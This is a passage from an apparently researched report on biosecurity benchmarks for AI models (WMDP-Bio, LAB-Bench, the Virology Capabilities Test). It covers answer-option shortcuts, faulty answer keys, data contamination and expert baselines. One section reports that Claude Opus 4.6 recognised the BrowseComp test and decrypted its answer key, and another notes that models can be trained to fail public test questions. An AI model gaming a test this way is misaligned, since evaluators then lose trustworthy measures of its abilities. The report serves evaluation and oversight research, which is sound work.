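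*Circuit breaking* is a form of further training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Unlike the models discussed above, models trained this way often failed even when given text that contained the answer, so the training had impaired more than their recall.

The same may apply to unlearning with RMU. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on WMDP-Bio, while models that had never read most of the material scored 40%. The models differ in other ways, but one that had only lost the knowledge should still be able to use clues in the answer options. Part of the drop in Zephyr-7B's score therefore probably reflects damage to how it processes biological text.

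### Guesses that draw on partial knowledge

The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut items and by 8.5 points on the others. If shortcuts were only tricks of wording, the shortcut items should have shown a smaller drop than the others, because a model doesn't need virology papers to pick the longest option.

Options can also give away the answer when only one of them is true. Suppose the four are "whales lay eggs", "whales breathe air", "whales have gills" and "whales are cold-blooded". Anyone who knows about whales will pick the second without seeing the question. Someone who has never heard of whales can't do this, because they can't tell which statement is true. If many of the 405 items are like this, filtering out the biology would remove the knowledge that makes the guess possible.

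Part of the difference also arises because the unfiltered model scored 48 points above chance on the shortcut items and only 18 above chance on the others, so its score on the shortcut items could fall further. The strong filter cut the first margin to 24 points and the second to just under 10, roughly halving both. By this measure, success on the shortcut items depended on the texts it removed about as much as success on the rest did.

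The two filtered models did equally well on the 868 items, within the margin of error, but the weak-filter model scored nearly 8 points higher on the shortcut items. Its training data included more of the harmless science that mentions specialist terms, and that exposure may be enough to spot an implausible option without knowing the answer. Each filter had only one training run, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

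O'Brien's team rewrote the papers with deliberate errors and also trained filtered models on them, hoping to lower scores further, but the scores often rose. The team suspects that even the false text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit the multiple-choice format.

Studies of ordinary exams also find that guessing from the options involves some knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the options and examined the reasoning of several. GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way on ARC, a test of school science. Some models relied on superficial clues, but many recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9%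 of the time if they answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer, although these explanations passed several checks of whether they fitted the answers.

This distinction can greatly reduce the number of items that count as flawed. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 12 multiple-choice tests. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone. When the researchers excluded items where the models had worked out the question, 6% remained. Removing such items from the tests didn't change the ranking of ten models, which matches the result for WMDP-Bio. The audit of WMDP-Bio didn't separate the two kinds of success, so the 405 items it flagged probably include some that do test biology. Dropping them all makes the cleaner set less vulnerable to tricks but loses some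 information about what models know.

A model that can guess from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it is also given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose this habit and found no sign that they relied on it. That result may not extend to specialist virology, where a weak model more often lacks the knowledge to answer and so may guess from the options more often.

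Shortcuts are common in other question banks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick answers without seeing any questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, which seem to have been easier to tell apart from the right ones. Adding options therefore lowered the score expected from random guessing but gave the trained model more clues to the right answer.

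### Wrong answer keys

Shortcuts make scores too high, but errors in the answer key usually make them too low, because a model that knows the subject is marked wrong for correct answers. Answer-key errors affect strong models most, since those models make few real mistakes.

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind WMDP. The research company FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

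In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using outside specialists, models and their own reviewers. They passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Among the biology and medicine items that failed the first check, 38% had an invalid answer, nearly always because it was wrong. Models typically scored 7 to 10 points higher after the corrections.

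Estimates of how many questions are faulty depend on which ones the auditors examine. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong in every attempt. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 failures would by itself lift the score to about 82%, so the selection explains part of the rise. The audit also left in faulty questions where the model's answer happened to match the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found wrong or physically impossible answers in 16.

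WMDP-Bio is unlikely to have errors on the scale FutureHouse reported. The best open model in Meta's tests agreed with the answer key on 86% of items. If 29% of the key's answers were wrong, the model would have had to reproduce many of the same mistakes, which is possible only through luck, memorisation or a widely shared error. A smaller share of wrong answers in the key would still affect the highest scores. If 5% were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%, and evaluators could mistake the missing points for gaps in its knowledge.

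Asking specialists to answer questions without seeing the answer key is a good way to check the key. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry question bank, had eight chemists answer 600 of its questions this way. They averaged only 73.3%, but at least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions, and it received the most votes on 99.7%. Their errors were spread over different wrong options. If a question had a second correct answer, many of the errors would have been votes for that option.

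Hiring eight specialists per question is expensive, so researchers also use statistics to choose which questions specialists should check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models. An expert who checked the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that remained after earlier revisions.

Repairing test items can create new errors. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 10% of MMLU items break the rule of having a single correct answer, compared with 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one case, the right answer was "zero" and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. When they asked three language models to rewrite badly written items, 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had at least one new error.

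### Free-text answers

The most direct way to remove shortcuts is to drop the answer options. Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, in which a model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This check is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

To test the method, they measured how well its grades agreed with reliable ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On competition mathematics, which a program can grade exactly, even a small matching model reached 0.97. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mainly because models picked right answers that they couldn't produce without the options. On harder science questions, people graded the answers by hand, and recent matching models agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level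 science test, fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed, and the best model got 60%. Removing the options may therefore make a question bank useful again when models seem to have reached its ceiling.

Cloze scoring did worst in the mathematics test, with an agreement of 0.07. Mathematics problems usually have to be worked out in steps, which this format gives a model no chance to do. Cloze scoring may suit the recall of biological facts better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the filtered models' low scores on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, because a format that misses much of a model's knowledge will give low scores even to models with a fair amount of it.

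Many items in an existing bank can't be converted to free text. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because these had several possible answers or relied on the options to show what kind of answer was wanted. Most of the remaining questions were in science and mathematics. WMDP-Bio would lose at least some of the 197 items that didn't work in the cloze format, and probably others that are too vague without options.

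Grading can also go wrong. On one of the physics banks that Ansari and colleagues checked, a rule-based program gave no credit for a correct formula because it was written differently from the reference. Better grading and the removal of faulty questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that bank from 26.5% to 90.2%. A matching model avoids this mistake, but the model being tested might fool it by giving a vague answer or several answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this. They suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside free-text ones, so that a model that does well only in free text arouses suspicion.

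### Why evaluators keep multiple choice

O'Brien's team kept using multiple choice after finding these flaws because their models had not been trained for conversation. Such a model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so a free-text test would partly measure whether it had learned to reply. With lettered options, a program only has to read off the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This matters for safety research because developers often need to know how a change in training data affected a model before they have turned it into a chatbot.

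The full multiple-choice bank is also cheap to run, although this advantage has shrunk. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 chat models, because the models wrote longer responses when given options. Reading off a single answer letter is still cheaper than either method. The full bank also has years of older results for comparison, many more than the cleaned versions have.

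The flaws matter least when evaluators compare similar models on the same items. The unfiltered and filtered models were given the same long answers and implausible options, and the gap between them appeared on the full bank, on the 868 cleaner items and in the cloze format. Its size still varied, from 13 points for the strong filter on the full bank to 8.5 on the cleaner items. The flaws matter more for absolute thresholds. If a developer had decided in advance that any model scoring above 45% needed further testing, a model could have passed that threshold by always picking the longest option.

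## LAB-Bench and the leakage of questions and answers

The flaws in WMDP-Bio's answer options were present at release, but contamination builds up afterwards, as copies of the questions and answers spread online. LAB-Bench, a bank of biology questions that FutureHouse released in July 2024, is a good case to study because FutureHouse planned for contamination from the start.

### A test of ordinary laboratory work

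FutureHouse wanted to measure progress towards its goal of automating scientific research. Rodriques (2024) announced *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Some require the model to find facts in papers or databases, read figures and tables, or work with biological sequences such as DNA, and 41 are long problems about cloning genes.

ProtocolQA is the category that matters most for risk testing. A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. As Meta explains, the question writers took published protocols and introduced errors by changing or leaving out a step. The model reads about the result of the flawed procedure and picks the correction. If the protocol were a bread recipe, the writer might delete the yeast, report that the loaf came out flat and offer several remedies.

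None of LAB-Bench's questions concern weapons, but Meta used ProtocolQA and the sequence questions to assess biological risk, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of leading models, used ProtocolQA to measure laboratory troubleshooting. Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of model tests, also includes *LAB-Bench*. Evaluators probably use these questions because troubleshooting is closer than textbook recall to the tacit knowledge that beginners lack, the questions are harmless enough to publish, and FutureHouse had already collected human scores. Using them to assess risk also requires assuming that skill with ordinary protocols carries over to dangerous ones.

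The human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a literature-search tool for AI models, reports a score of 69.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Models have passed the human score on the cloning problems, although Rodriques warned that the human score might be unreasonably low because many of the experts didn't find the long questions worth their time.

FutureHouse published 80% of LAB-Bench's questions and kept 20% private to monitor contamination. The private questions are ordinary ones, and their value depends on nobody having seen them. By contrast, 122 biology questions were withheld from WMDP because reviewers considered them too sensitive to publish.

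### How answers get into training data

The simplest way for a test to leak is for a developer to collect training text from web pages that include the questions and answers. Reworded copies can also raise scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of leaks by the safeguard they defeat, cites an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that some filters for high-quality text raise the share of leaked test questions in the training data, presumably because exam questions resemble good educational writing.

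People also discuss test questions and post solutions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of these solutions and discussions can remain after a developer has removed the questions. Anthropic similarly found that reworded questions from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, remained in the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 after filtering, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, the model made a mistake in its working and reached a five-digit answer, but then wrote down the correct three-digit one.

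New datasets made from old question banks spread the answers further. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks. Most of its literature questions are new, but some are reworded from the original bank, so a model that had memorised those answers could use them again. Developers sometimes train on public test questions deliberately. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public part of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles whose official score comes from a private part. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes that test questions increasingly appear in datasets used in later stages of training, which makes contamination more likely and harder to detect.

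A model can also learn from the documents the questions were based on, even if no copy of the questions is online. ProtocolQA's protocols were public before the questions were written. A model that has memorized the original protocol can spot the altered step by comparison, without working out why the experiment failed.

### Leaked answers and learned biology

Whether training on the source documents counts as leakage depends on what the test measures. Many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers. A model that learned a fact from one of those papers has the knowledge and could pass it on, so it should get credit for the answer. ProtocolQA is supposed to test reasoning about failed experiments. A model that remembers the protocol can answer correctly without that skill, and its memory won't help a user whose experiment failed for a different reason. Memorising an answer key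 is leakage on both tests, because it teaches the model little that it could use on a new question about the same subject.

A score is hard to trace to particular documents. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, searched the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning for long words from the test's correct answers. At least one such word appeared there for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but many of the matches were coincidences. A substantial share of the questions therefore depend on knowledge from elsewhere in a model's training data. *ICCU* (2026) likewise finds that WMDP's subject matter overlaps with ordinary training text so much that researchers can test unlearning on a model without first teaching it the material.

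A test by the EMBL researchers gives indirect evidence of how much of LAB-Bench a recent model has memorised. They removed the answer options from 91 of the questions about scientific papers. Two years after the bank's release, GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% of them correctly from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with the EMBL tool, which searches a database of life-science papers. The model evidently couldn't recall most of the answers, even if its training data contained copies of them. It might still recognise them among four options, and the result doesn't extend to the other seven categories.

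### Looking up answers during the test

A model with web access can find answers that were never in its training data, and people can look up answers online too. A few participants in the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on HLE early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

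In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model finds test material while searching the web. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, which searches in many steps, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They counted three kinds of leak: a search result that points to the test itself, a page that contains the question or its source passage, and a page that contains both question and answer. The program often found traces of the test, but these helped consistently only when they included the answer. On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied set of medical entrance-exam questions, it found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

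Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4 points on 149 HLE questions in biology and medicine. This matches the gap between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups are equally hard. The program found an explicit answer to only three questions, which could have added about 2 points at most, so 4 points is probably too high for this set.

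Frequent leakage can also leave a score almost unchanged. For 60 of 100 medical exam questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 97% without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

Restricting the search to curated sources doesn't prevent leakage when a test's questions come from those sources. Another system, Valyu, appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It found no leaked answers to the same exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles. ProtocolQA has the same weakness. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes blocking protocols.io, a website that hosts laboratory protocols, when it gives ProtocolQA to models that can browse.

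Blocking known pages works only until a model finds another copy. A strong model can also reach answers in other unintended ways, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure facts online that is unrelated to hazardous knowledge. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model recognised the test and decrypted the answer key. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, after an improved detection program flagged 11 answers reached in unintended ways that the earlier program had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 5 of its 11 flagged questions right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

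These corrections are small, but they cover only the leaks that the first program missed and the second one caught. The re-run is a better check than marking flagged answers wrong, because it shows which questions the model could answer without the leak.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving every model the same closed collection of documents to search. This makes comparisons fair, but it is less realistic for risk testing, because someone planning an attack could search the whole web, but would not find an answer key to their particular problem. A closed collection therefore needs to be large enough to include the useful science, without including the test's questions and answers.

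### Searching the training data

Before training a model, a developer can look for test questions in its data by searching for a *canary*, a distinctive string of characters that the makers of a question bank put in its files. Anthropic drops documents that contain well-known canaries. But someone who copies a question to a forum usually leaves out the canary, and canaries don't help if a developer doesn't filter for them. Anthropic suggests that people who publish models' answers to test questions include canaries with the answers too.

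Another way to detect leakage is to plant special questions in a bank before release and later check whether a model responds to them in a way that suggests it has seen them. This cannot work on banks that are already public, which is why *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) did not use it and why it is too late for WMDP and the public part of LAB-Bench.

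Developers also search training data for text that overlaps with tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents with five or more exact matches to question-and-answer pairs. For longer test material, it removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token runs matched a test. The exact-match rule would miss a page that quotes four questions, and both rules would probably miss a page that rewords them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that rewording often defeats such filters. Stricter thresholds would catch more copies but start to remove ordinary papers on the same subjects.

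Even a confirmed match between a test question and the training data doesn't show how much the copy helped the model. *Gaperon* found that one small model, OLMo-2-1B, scored 4.3 points higher on questions with exact copies in its training data than on others. Leakage may explain the difference, but the copied questions could also have been easier. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models, because the training data is secret.

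### Testing the model for memorised questions

Without the training data, an evaluator has to look for signs of leaked questions in the model's behaviour. One test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models sometimes complete text exactly without having trained on it, and that a short round of further training can hide real contamination. Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether it has seen that text, but they do little better than guessing when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. Combining these weak signals over a whole question bank helps, but this requires a comparable set of questions that the model has certainly not seen.

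A simpler check for multiple-choice banks is to shuffle the options. A model that has memorised "the answer is C" will go wrong when the right answer moves to A. The check misses models that have memorised the wording of the answer, which is the more useful kind of memory. It can also raise false alarms, because some models pick options in certain positions more often whether or not they have seen the question. Wang and colleagues saw an accidental version of this check when websites listed the options in a different order from the test. The search program sometimes copied the wrong letter at first, then corrected itself after another step or two.

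Evaluators can also compare models trained before and after a bank's release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in the original LAB-Bench tests, so the bank can't have been public when its developer collected the training data. GPT-5.4 came much later. LAB-Bench lets models decline to answer, so the EMBL figures for ProtocolQA separate how often each model answered from how often it was right:

| | Questions answered | Answers correct | Overall accuracy |
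|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91.0% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 66.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.5% | 74.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored 21 points higher overall. Much of that gain comes from answering more questions. If it had answered only 73% of them with the same success rate, it would have scored 54%. The rest of the gain could come from leakage or from two years of progress in biology and reasoning. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need a second set of equally hard, unpublished questions. If GPT-5.4 beat the earlier model by much more on the public questions than on the unpublished ones, leakage would be the likely cause.

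Models score 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, but LABBench2 doesn't provide that second set because Laurent and colleagues made its tasks harder on purpose. They replaced multiple choice with open answers and often required the model to find the relevant document itself. Those changes could account for the whole drop.

### Comparing public and withheld questions

FutureHouse's private questions allow a more direct check. If a test's developers choose the private questions at random, the public ones should be equally hard. A model that does clearly better on the public questions has probably seen some of them.

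Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of the public questions and would get a share $t$ right without any leak. If it answers every memorised question correctly, its public score is

$$m + (1-m)\,t$$

If a model has memorised a fifth of the public questions and can answer 60% of the others correctly, its public score should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Its private score should be about 60%, which is 8 points lower.

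Chance could produce a gap of nearly that size. With 1,000 public and 250 private questions, the 95% margin on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{1000} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{250}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 points. The 8-point gap barely exceeds it, and in about a third of such tests bad luck in the choice of questions would pull the observed gap below the margin. An evaluator could therefore miss the memorisation of a fifth of the bank. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small private part. Splitting the same 1,250 questions equally would reduce the margin to 5.3 points, at the cost of publishing fewer questions.

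The check works worst on the strongest models. The expected gap is $m(1-t)$, since a memorised answer adds nothing when the model would have been right anyway. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, memorising a fifth of the bank produces a gap of only 2 percentage points. Leakage also distorts such a model's score less, but it could still raise the score above a threshold.

LAB-Bench as a whole has nearly twice as many questions as the example, but risk evaluators often use only ProtocolQA. The percentages in the EMBL paper are consistent with a public set of 108 ProtocolQA questions, which would leave about 27 private ones. With those numbers, the margin in the example grows to about 20 points, and evaluators could use the private questions to detect memorisation only if it were massive.

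Private questions don't reveal every kind of leak either. If the public and private questions both come from published protocols, a model that has memorised the protocols will do well on both sets. Many of the sequence problems are written to a template, so a model trained on the public ones may have learned a narrow routine that also solves the private ones.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much contamination raises scores on WMDP or LAB-Bench. The available evidence on contamination comes from medicine, mathematics and general web search. It suggests that some contamination of both tests is likely, since both have been online since 2024, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract from a model's score.

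### Why hazardous subjects are different

Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is. This benefits the developer on a mathematics or coding test, but on a hazardous-knowledge test it makes the model look more dangerous, and a high score may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. The error at least leads to too much caution rather than too little. However, the possibility of leakage also gives a company an excuse to dismiss a worrying score as contamination, which is hard to disprove without questions the model did not see in training.

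Safety training aimed at the question bank lowers a model's score, as can happen when a developer uses WMDP to choose an unlearning method. This can cancel out the effect of leakage. If the model that scored 68% in the example then refuses one question in eight, whether or not it knows the answer, its score falls to 59.5%. That is almost exactly its true accuracy, so neither problem would be visible from the score alone. Withheld questions could help here too, because a model that does noticeably worse on the public questions may have been trained to fail them.

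Secrecy prevents most copying. For its own troubleshooting test, OpenAI asked PhD-level experts to write out protocols they had used in the laboratory but that weren't available online, so the source documents were protected as well as the questions. After checks, it kept 52 protocols, with three questions on each. The planted errors concern physical steps that written protocols often describe poorly.

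But outsiders can't easily examine a private test. Researchers found the shortcuts in WMDP-Bio and the wrong answers in HLE because the questions in both tests were public. A private test could have the same faults, and its owner would have to find them alone. If the owner is the company whose model is being tested, the public has to trust the company's questions, answer key and account of the result. An independent owner avoids that conflict of interest but usually has to send the questions to the company's servers to test an unreleased model, so the company could keep copies.

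Several compromises give approved outsiders access to the questions while making copying harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that users register and agree not to redistribute them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical tests, also gives credit for encrypted files and canaries, and doesn't require a guarantee that a question bank is free of contamination. Encryption offers limited protection when the model being tested can obtain both the file and the means to decrypt it, as the BrowseComp case shows.

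Publishing a random part of the bank, as FutureHouse did, helps detect leaks and also lets outsiders check the public questions for shortcuts and wrong answers. The rate of faults they find is a fair estimate of the rate in the private questions. This works less well for a bank such as WMDP, which withheld questions because of their content, so its private questions differ from the public ones in the respect that matters most.

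The more lasting solution is to keep writing new questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports the argument that only tests built after a model's training data cutoff will stay reliable. This is unusually expensive for hazardous subjects, because specialists have to screen each new question as well as write it.

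## The Virology Capabilities Test: questions drawn from laboratory experience

ProtocolQA's questions come from published protocols, which a model may have memorised. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) draws instead on problems that virologists met in their own laboratories, which a model is less likely to have seen. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety released the test in April 2025. It has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

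A similar question about gardening might show a tomato plant with yellow lower leaves, describe the pot and the watering, and list six statements about causes and remedies. An experienced tomato grower would probably recognise the problem, while a web search for "yellow tomato leaves" would turn up a dozen possible causes and little help in choosing between them.

### Writing and reviewing the questions

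SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six years. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of them submitted a total of more than 500 questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors had no questions in the final set.

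Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. People without a virology background then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped the questions that these non-experts could answer. The whole process eliminated more than a third of the submitted questions.

The web check seems to have worked, since beginners who had only the internet got about 5% of a sample of the questions right in a later study by Zhang and colleagues. But the answers may still be scattered across the web, where beginners would struggle to find them. SecureBio thinks that models pieced them together from papers, online forums and patents.

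The test covers virology methods that could serve both research and weapons. It leaves out general molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. Like WMDP, it is therefore a proxy with the most sensitive material removed.

SecureBio has described the test publicly but restricts access to the questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants agreed not to share the questions, and the staff who collected the answers couldn't see the answer key. The major AI labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores. Restricting access keeps the questions off the open web, but each company still has to keep them out of its own training data.

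SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading developers (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). SecureBio is more independent than a company testing its own model, but it earns money from companies whose models it assesses.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The questions can be asked in single-answer, multiple-response or open-ended format. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response version, with four to ten statements per question. Ho and Berg note that this format was harder for models than either of the other two.

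All-or-nothing scores hide how good the individual judgements are. If someone judges each of $k$ statements correctly with the same probability $q$, independently of the others, a score of $a$ on whole questions corresponds to

$$q = a^{1/k}$$

With six statements, a score of 22.1% corresponds to judging 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 43.8% to judging 87% correctly. The second score is about twice the first, but the error rate per statement falls only from 22% to 13%. These figures are a rough guide because they assume that each judgement is independent, and real judgements about one experiment are not.

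Formatting can also lower a model's score. When Reflection AI ran the test, the instructions included a placeholder with a dollar sign for the chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign, which made the grading program treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before grading.

### The expert baseline

To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions that matched their declared areas of expertise. According to AI Frontiers, the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the full set of questions.

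The experts had the advantage of answering only questions in their own fields, while the models had to answer all of them. But the time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues put the experts at a disadvantage. A researcher with a failed experiment can think about it for days or test an explanation with another experiment. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls showing pictures and notebook pages to several colleagues, some of whom had worked with a technique for many years. The baseline therefore measures how well one specialist can advise on short notice, and a working laboratory can usually do better.

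The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. It compares this to the wisdom of crowds, since a model has learned from the writing of many specialists. If that is right, o3's lead comes from breadth of knowledge and doesn't show that it reasons better than a virologist about an unfamiliar problem.

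### What "better than 94% of experts" means

The averages of 22.1% and 43.8% come from different sets of questions. For a fairer comparison, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. AI Frontiers places o3 in the 95th percentile.

The percentage of experts a model beats doesn't show how large its lead is. A model that always got one more question right than the expert it was compared with would beat 100% of them. Under strict marking, o3 failed 56% of the questions, so beating experts doesn't mean it is usually right.

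The number of questions limits the precision of these scores. The usual formula gives o3's 43.8% on 322 questions a margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points, so its lead over the expert average is too large to come from a lucky choice of questions. The margin is much wider for an individual expert, at roughly 18 points for someone who answers 20 questions and gets about 22% right. This random error tends to pull the share of experts that o3 beats towards 50%, so it gives no reason to think that the 94% figure is too high.

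The expert group also seems to have been small. The percentages SecureBio published would fit a group of 36, of whom o3 would have beaten 34. Even if those 36 were a random sample of virologists, o3 might beat anywhere from about 82% to 98% of the whole profession. The experts were volunteers, many recruited at one conference, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The baseline also makes it harder to use a low score to rule out danger. Trained virologists average 22% on this test, and some of them could do serious harm if they wanted to. AI Frontiers warns that companies are starting to set thresholds so high that a real virologist would count as no cause for concern. The comparison is inexact because a virologist also has practical skills that the test doesn't measure, while a model can offer only advice. Still, a model would have to score well below the expert average for the result to be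 reassuring.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Models had passed the typical expert long before anyone had a test to show it. The first to beat more than half of the virologists was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, which beat 67% of them. Later models did better:

| Model | VCT score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
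| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | 100% |

The Claude Opus 4.5 score comes from TakeOverBench and the others from SecureBio. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a year after publishing the o3 result, and found that it beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, a range so narrow that it can only describe variation between the model's repeated runs of the same test. The margin of error from the choice of questions is still more than 5 points.

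SecureBio later assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite that assessment as evidence that AI models can outperform experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

A revised version released in July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI gave these 107 to its own Beam and 12 other models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, while Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the questions without images. With only 107 questions, a score near 52% has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so the order of the leading models means little. The scores are also not comparable with those in the table, which cover the original question bank and its images. Still, models outside any company's control now score more than twice as high as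 specialists on the questions without images.

A score of 52% seems to leave much room for improvement. Anthropic had already called the test saturated in its Claude 4 report because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8% and, after such a careful review, wrong answer keys could hardly explain the remaining errors.

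Even so, the real ceiling on scores is probably below 100%. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and Ho and Berg point out that some questions are so specialised that experts may disagree about the answers. Multiple-response questions are especially sensitive to such disputes, because one wrongly labelled statement makes the question's whole key wrong. If 3% of statements were independently mislabelled, about 19% of seven-statement questions would have a wrong key.

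These disputes get harder to settle as models improve. When a model that outscores every available specialist disagrees with the answer key, another specialist's opinion may not be enough to show which is right. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) says that testing beyond expert level will need new tools. For now, SecureBio runs models from nine companies under the same settings, publishes their scores on a public dashboard and watches for saturation.

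### Three companion tests

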